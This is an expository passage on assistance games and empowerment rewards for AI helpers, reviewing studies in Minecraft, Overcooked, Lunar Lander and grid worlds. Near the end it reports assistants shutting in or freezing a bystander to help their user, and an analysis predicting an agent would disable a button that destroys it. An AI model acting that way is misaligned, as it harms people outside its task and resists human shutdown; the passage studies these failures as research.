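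An agent that never watches the person gains nothing on average. If it does watch, guessing the first block and waiting are equally good, because a guess is as likely to gain 1 point as to lose 1. Waiting is better if mistakes lose more points. For example, if a wrong block loses 2 because it gets in the person's way, guessing once averages 3.5, compared with 4 for waiting. *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers on a similar task with coloured blocks, describes the same trade-off. A helper that infers the goal late can't help much, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur large penalties.

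Digging avoids the trade-off because it is useful whichever colour the person wants. More generally, if the agent thinks the wall is red with probability *p*, placing a red block is worth

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1$$

on average. If the person wants a foundation with probability *q*, and digging an unwanted one costs 1, digging is worth 2*q* − 1. It beats waiting when *q* is above 1/2, and it beats building when *q* is also higher than the probability of the likelier colour. An agent that is 90 percent sure about the foundation and has no idea about the colour should dig, which is worth 0.8, while waiting or guessing is worth 0. This matters most when time is short. If the pair has time to do everything, digging first only means that they finish sooner.

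Real people make mistakes, so one block doesn't settle the colour. The agent updates its belief *b* about the goal with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human model's estimate of the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ takes the action the agent just saw. If people pick the right colour nine times out of ten, one red block raises the probability of a red wall from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent's next red block is worth 0.8 on average.

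### Why assistance games seemed too hard

These calculations take a few lines with two colours, but they quickly become unmanageable with many goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem with a single decision maker who doesn't know the goal. This greatly simplifies the problem, but at every step the planner still has to choose a rule specifying the human's action for each possible goal. If there are 10 possible actions, there are 10² = 100 such rules for 2 goals and 10²⁰ for 20 goals.

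Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this explosion in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human already knows the goal, the planner can work out the human's action for each goal separately. But it still had to plan for everything the robot might come to believe. Tests of assistance games stayed small, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

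Assistance games also need a good model of the human. The best pair of policies depends on the two players agreeing on it beforehand, which a designer can't arrange with a stranger. The agent has to predict what the person will do, and earlier agents trained in *Overcooked* showed that it can do this very badly with unfamiliar partners.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems in a much larger task. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the block-building game *Minecraft*. Only the person sees a transparent outline of the finished house. The world measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each of which can be one of ten types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, though most actions are impossible at any given moment.

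The reward depends on $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state *s* into the goal $\theta$:

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

where *s′* is the state after both players have acted. A correct action by either player earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1, as with the wall.

The researchers first tried PPO, which had also been used to train the *Honor of Kings* agents. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but it failed as an assistant. Credit assignment was difficult because the reward also depended on what the human did. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned that building lowered its reward and ended up building almost nothing.

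One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. It would then have the same incentive as the agents in *Gathering*, who competed for apples.

AssistanceZero learns to predict its partner's goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the winning condition. An assistant is given neither its partner's goal nor their next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both the finished house the person wants and what the person will do next. The network's other two outputs are promising actions for the assistant and an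 estimate of future reward.

To choose an action, the program imagines many possible continuations of the game. In each one, it picks an action for itself and draws a likely action for the person from the network's prediction. It then works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

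Here *h* is the history of the game so far, *h′* is the history with the two new actions added, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of each goal. The person's imagined action is part of *h′* because the assistant could learn something about the goal from it. When the program reaches a situation it hasn't yet considered, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and starts another continuation. The actions it explores most often are the ones it rates best.

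For each position in the world, the program predicts the probability of each of the ten block types. This takes 11 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 11,000 numbers and avoids listing 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities are enough because the reward adds up block by block, so the value of placing a block depends on how likely that block is to be correct in that position.

During training, the network learns to match the results of the search, the rewards that followed, the real plan of the house and the person's real actions. Once trained, the network did just as well without searching, so the search mainly helped it learn. In a separate test, an assistant without memory of earlier steps was almost useless, which suggests that the full version learns the goal by watching its partner.

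### Results with human models

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and used them to compare eight models of human behaviour. Two models that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and had nearly finished their houses after 10 minutes, when people had completed about 80 percent. Models that copied the recorded actions predicted people much better but built too slowly, and the best of them had completed 41 percent after 10 minutes. Adding search to that model raised the figure to 75 percent and made its predictions only slightly worse.

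The researchers compared AssistanceZero with PPO using a model that copied people, and with two imitation-trained assistants using the model that added search. One of these assistants worked like autocomplete: it predicted the builder's next action and took that action itself when its confidence was high enough. The other was trained further on recordings of an experienced player acting as an assistant.

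| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
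| Imitation and search | Copy of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the table, an action is a block placed or broken. AssistanceZero saved the first human model 42 of its 200 actions and the second 66 of its 245, and more of the house got built in both cases. The imitation assistants saved only 4 or 5 actions. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the copy of a human assistant, so its small saving wasn't due to a lack of tuning, but they had few recordings of a human assistant for it to learn from.

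### Results with people

Sixteen study participants then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with the copy of a human assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan.

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Laidlaw and colleagues chart this reduction as a proportion of each person's actions when building alone, but don't give the number of actions saved. The savings of 42 and 66 actions apply only to the human models.

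People rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human player. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an agent can help someone without knowing their goal in advance, even when there are too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence about how much the agent helps people, because the study was small and each participant worked on only one house. The participants also hadn't chosen their houses, so the study didn't test help with goals they had set themselves.

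AssistanceZero's policy is also not guaranteed to be close to the best possible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) developed the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee, for games that the two players play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The researchers also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. That limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in an ordinary game. A bigger practical difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if the human also follows a particular learning method.

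### When the agent misreads the person

After one red block, the agent in the wall example was 90 percent sure that the person wanted a red wall, because it assumed that people pick the right colour nine times out of ten. If this person instead grabs whichever block is nearest, the agent still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of the person is wrong. The red block is no evidence of the colour they want, so the agent's next red block is worth 0 on average instead of 0.8.

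The agent can also be wrong about which options the person had. If only red blocks were within reach, picking a red one is not evidence that the person prefers red. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that in the most extreme case, this kind of error leads a robot to believe the opposite of what the person wants.

An agent can misjudge what its partner wants if it misunderstands how they make mistakes. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. If the agent assumes that they considered both, it will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of how people err made the inferred goals far less accurate than the errors themselves did. Some kinds of irrationality even made goals easier to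 infer, as long as the agent knew about them.

An agent that infers its partner's goal relies on a model of human behaviour, which will never be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that in specially constructed cases, a tiny error in the model can cause an arbitrarily large error about the goal. Under reasonable conditions, however, the error about the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models reliably help. The *Minecraft* results are consistent with this second finding. The assistants that did worst across all eight human models were those trained with the two models that simply maximised reward, which were also the worst at predicting people.

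A wrong model can even leave a person unable to correct the agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, so someone who wants A always starts at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to start in either place. If the robot's initial belief in A is *b* and the person puts a block at the side, the new belief is

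$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Suppose the person wants A and *b*, the robot's initial belief in A, is 0.3. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises to only 0.46, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B. The person can't get A with either move whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

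Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to consider how it will interpret their actions. It then reads a block at the side as A and a block on top as B, whatever it believed before. They prove that this gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. However, someone who wants B and puts the first block at the side without thinking about signals would now get the wrong shape. They argue that the change is still worthwhile because it gives people more control over the result. That seems right for someone who has learned how the robot interprets their actions, but less so for a first-time user.

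### Goals the agent doesn't consider

Suppose the person wants a wall with alternating red and blue blocks. They place a red block, and the agent, now 90 percent sure of a red wall, puts another red block beside it, where a blue one should go. The person's next block is blue, which brings the agent's belief back to 50 percent. After ten blocks of each colour, the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, although anyone watching could see the pattern. It treats half of the person's blocks as mistakes because an alternating pattern isn't among the goals it considers.

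*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes this problem in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm because they want it to stay further away, but the robot's hypotheses about what people want don't include distance from the person, so it takes the push as evidence of some other preference. Tracking uncertainty over these hypotheses doesn't help, because the robot still assumes that one of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain each correction, and learn less from corrections they explain badly. In a study with people, this reduced unintended learning.

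An agent can also generate possible goals as it goes, instead of choosing from a fixed list. *MindZero* requires its helper to do this at every step, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies large pretrained models to the problem in robots that share control with a person. The agent should then be less likely to overlook an ordinary goal such as stripes, though it may still miss an unusual one. Another approach is to reward the agent for the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much the person's actions can affect what happens next, so that the agent doesn't have to guess the goal.

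AssistanceZero could represent a striped wall because it makes a separate prediction for every position. But it can only represent goals that are arrangements of blocks, so it can't represent a person's wish to be the one who places them.

### Work the person wanted to do

The *Minecraft* reward for a correct block is the same whoever places it. Suppose one block is left, and the agent could place it now but the person would need one more step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the block is worth 1 if the agent places it and 0.9 if the person does, so the agent places it. Even an agent that has inferred the plan of the house perfectly can therefore place the last block when the person was looking forward to doing so.

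An experiment by Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, shows how much this can matter. In a virtual-reality puzzle game, 24 players had to push coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each played alone and with an AI companion that helped in three different ways. They rated their workload from 0 to 20 and answered a standard questionnaire about their experience of the game, on which higher scores are better:

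| Who did what | Workload | Experience | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Companion carried out spoken commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Player and companion agreed on a plan and shared the work | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Companion did everything | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

The companion that did everything finished the puzzle and saved players the most effort, but nobody preferred it. One player said it was "more like an experience or guidance than a game." The questionnaire exaggerates the difference somewhat because it covers qualities such as challenge and control, which are bound to score badly when the player has nothing to do. This mode also removed all conversation with the companion, which players may have missed. Even so, a reward based only on finished puzzles would have given this companion the highest possible score.

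People can value doing things themselves outside games too. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects while a program corrected their steering. More correction improved their performance but made them feel less in control. The paper also cites a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. On average, they were more satisfied steering a robot arm by hand than letting it work by itself, although steering took much more effort.

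Assistance games can accommodate this because the goal $\theta$ can describe anything the person cares about, including who does the work. Suppose the person gets an extra value *u* from placing the last block themselves. Leaving it to them is then worth 0.9(1 + *u*), which is more than 1 when *u* is above about 0.11, so even a mild wish to finish the wall would make the agent hold back.

But the designer has to include *u* among the possible preferences, and the agent has to find out how large it is. This is hard to learn by watching, because a person who enjoys building and a person who would gladly hand over the job may place blocks in exactly the same way. *u* may also vary from task to task. The player who felt that the companion had taken away the game also said that such a companion could take over the repetitive daily tasks in *Genshin Impact*, another game they played. In the mode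 with the best experience score, the companion didn't have to infer any of this, because it waited for the player to tell it what to do.

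## Rewarding the partner's freedom to act

An agent that has to infer its partner's goal can get it wrong, and it may never consider the right one. A designer can avoid this guesswork by rewarding the agent whenever the person gains the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. In the example of the coin behind the obstacle, such an agent wouldn't need to know whether the person wanted the coin. It would pull the obstacle aside because this lets them take the coin or leave it.

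### Measuring freedom in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the usual measure, *empowerment*, in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's next *T* actions can carry about the state of the world afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} \left[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \right]$$

Here *A* is the sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the state after them, and *H* is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference in the brackets is how much an observer would learn about the final state from knowing the person's actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do rather than what they will do.

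In a deterministic world, the actions settle the final state completely and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so with *N* reachable states

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 N$$

Suppose an obstacle confines a person to 2 cells of a grid. Their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent clears the obstacle and the person can reach 8 cells, their empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Adding another 2 bits would require 32 reachable cells, so the agent gains most by freeing someone who is nearly trapped.

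Empowerment also depends on how reliably the controls work. If the person can choose between two cells but the controls send them to the wrong one a tenth of the time, their empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Earlier researchers had suggested empowerment as a motive for companion characters in games. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", turned it into a reward for assistants and were, as far as they knew, the first to make the idea work with real people. Their agent maximises

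$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

They first tested it on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, who always headed straight for a goal. The agent could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives results from 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre:

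| Agent | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Maximises a cheaper substitute | 100% | 6.71 |

Inference failed when the agent put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the agent no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment agent has a reason to move such a block because it is in the person's way. But when the agent had a short list of goals that included the right one, inference was as reliable as empowerment and much quicker. Inference also did better when the person started in a corner, succeeding in at least 90 percent of trials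 even with a poor list of goals.

Calculating empowerment is too slow for an agent that learns while a person plays. A faster substitute simulates random action sequences and measures the variance, or spread, of the final states. The two measures can rank situations differently. Two equally likely cells ten steps apart have a variance of 25 and offer 1 bit of empowerment, while eight neighbouring cells in a row have a variance of 5.25 but offer 3 bits. Variance also rises if a gusty wind scatters the person at random, although this gives them no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes similar noise everywhere.

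One study tested the empowerment bonus with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's inputs. It remembered the last 20 of those inputs but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot trained with the bonus had learned, without being programmed to, to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

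People agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The bonus clearly helped people land, but it is less certain that they felt freer, even though the method is supposed to increase their control.

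The copilot helped when the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ was 0.001, but when the researchers set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

### Learning empowerment from play

Random simulations also become a poor guide in more complicated games. In a version of the grid with more blocks, the *AvE* agent did worse than one that moved at random, according to Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their alternative learns from actual play. It maximises *effective empowerment*, the information that the person's actions carry about later states given how that person really behaves:

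$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Neural networks learn to tell which later states really followed a given moment and which the researchers have mixed in from elsewhere. One network takes the person's action into account and another does not. The difference between their outputs gives the agent's reward, which approximates

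$$r \approx \log\frac{P(s^+\mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Suppose a person who turns left ends up in the pantry with probability 0.9, and the average probability over both ways they might turn is 0.5. When they turn left and reach the pantry, the agent's reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. If the agent blocks the pantry, the person ends up in the kitchen whichever way they turn, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The agent is therefore rewarded when the person's choices change what happens. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues has the same form but rewards the agent for changing what others do.

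Switching from possible to actual behaviour has a drawback. If the agent can already predict a person's every move from the state of the game, those moves carry no extra information, so the agent earns nothing for keeping the person's other options open.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in *Overcooked* with a model that imitated human play as the partner:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random actions |
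|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens without receiving a reward for soup, but the methods it was compared with were weak. In Cramped Room, the agent that inferred a reward did much worse than random actions, and the comparison left out agents trained with varied partners, such as Fictitious Co-Play. The new method's score of 8.4 in Coordination Ring is also low, averaging less than half a soup per game at the usual 20 points per soup.

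In one game in that kitchen, the agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. An agent trained to maximise score would probably have finished filling the fuller pot.

The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If *J* is the reward the person earns, averaged over all the goals they might have, then for an agent that looks far enough ahead

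$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly, so it promises little to someone with one particular goal.

None of these experiments included real people, as the researchers acknowledge. Several of the researchers later tested a related idea on people writing computer code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to complete only the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. They took training suggestions from existing programs and ended each one just before its combined probability fell below a threshold, which was 1/16 in the version people used. The same model,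 before this training, estimated the probabilities. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the first three have a combined probability of 0.36 and all four have 0.036, so the suggestion stops after the third.

Eighteen people used both this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that was limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 percent against 6.2) and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. However, some of the benefit may have come from the trained assistant's practice on similar programs, which the untrained version lacked. Each participant also worked on only one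 of two competition-style problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

### Options people give up and options nobody wants

Reaching a goal often means giving up alternatives. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

The hovering copilot may have had the same problem. A craft in the air can still go many places, but landing removes those options and ends the game. Similarly, while the coin is within reach, the person can choose whether to take it, which is worth 1 bit of empowerment. Once they take it, that choice is gone. An agent rewarded only for empowerment could therefore get more reward by moving the coin a little further away each time the person came close. It would then be competing with its partner again, even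 though it gets no reward for collecting the coin itself.

Extra options can also be worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an agent and a person who has three steps to act. The agent can unlock either a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about, or access to four goals, one of which the person wants.

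With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach one of four at any step, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore unlocks the board and leaves all four goals out of reach. The board also allows more final states, 64 compared with 5 for the goals. The paper proves that adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

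Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the controls respond as the player expects. If an agent swapped a player's left and right controls, the player could still reach all the same places, so their empowerment would be unchanged.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with some of this. The designer lists a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal *g*, the agent estimates $C_g$, the chance that this person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

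$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, eight goals that the person would reach half the time give log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, the same as two goals they would certainly reach. Swapped controls would lower the measure because the person would miss what they aimed for, and an overwhelming menu would lower it because people choose less accurately from a long list. The agent still doesn't have to guess which goal the person has now, but it needs a realistic model of how people pursue goals. The designer also has to list goals that people might actually have, because switches would count again if the list included every possible setting of the board.

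### Helping one person at another's expense

All these rewards are based on a single person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, examined what happens to somebody else in the same space. They built small grids with an assistant, a user it was meant to help and a bystander. The user and the bystander were both simulated and planned their own routes. Each earned a reward for reaching a goal, in some grids after picking up a key. They had no reason to compete, because neither's reward depended on the other's and both could stand on the goal at once.

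The researchers trained assistants with four rewards: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance measure from *AvE*, the number of cells the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's final position. They said that an assistant *disempowered* the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment with it than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

In the first grid, the user started in a corner behind a box. The assistant pushed the box into a narrow corridor, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. The user would have gained as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant never pulled the box back, because its reward did not depend on the bystander.

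The same thing happened in three other grids, with all four rewards. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. When it had no body and could move any box on the grid, it couldn't block anyone's path itself, but it still used boxes to disempower the bystander.

In the last grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. Users and bystanders couldn't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander was presumably less likely to get in the user's way. Agents in *Gathering* used the tagging beam in much the same way, removing a rival to collect more apples for themselves, but this assistant had no score of its own and froze the bystander to make more room for its partner.

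An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment can greatly reduce a bystander's empowerment for a small gain in the user's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the user and the bystander can each reach 8 cells if the assistant steps aside, but that the user can reach 9 and the bystander only 2 if it pushes the box. Pushing raises the user's empowerment from 3 bits to 3.17 and lowers the bystander's from 3 bits to 1, so the assistant pushes the box. In a team game, an agent assigned to one player could treat the other teammates the same way.

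To see how often this happened, Yang and colleagues moved the keys and goals to make 110 versions of the first grid. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, so the assistant couldn't block the corridor with the box. But the researchers designed the layout by hand, with a bottleneck and a trapped user, and they note that many layouts would not cause the problem. The result shows that the harm occurs very reliably where an assistant can close off a passage, but not how common such places are in games or homes.

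The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and did not significantly change it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment. In one layout the researchers examined closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random, so the user was still getting some help.

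A sum also allows one person's loss to pay for another's gain. If the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, an assistant can take away the bystander's only bit and raise the user to 5, and the total goes up from 2 to 5. Heitzig and Potham's proposal gives more weight to whoever has least. It combines the power $I_h$ of each person *h* as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ protects the least powerful more strongly. With $\xi = 1$, the starting position gives *P* = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. After the bystander loses their bit, *P* is −log₂(1/32 + 1) ≈ −0.04, and it stays below zero however much the user gains. The assistant could still take some room from a bystander who has plenty. If the user has 1 bit and the bystander 3, changing this to 3 and 2 raises *P* from 0.68 to 1.42.

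Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from principles about fairness and haven't yet tested it in experiments. Their analysis also predicts behaviour many people would object to. For example, the agent would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, though it would often let people pause it.

Both remedies require the agent to know who else is present and what each of them can do, which gets harder with more people. They also change what the user can expect from an assistant. A player who chooses an AI teammate may like that it leaves them the coin but be less happy when it spends time clearing a path for someone else.
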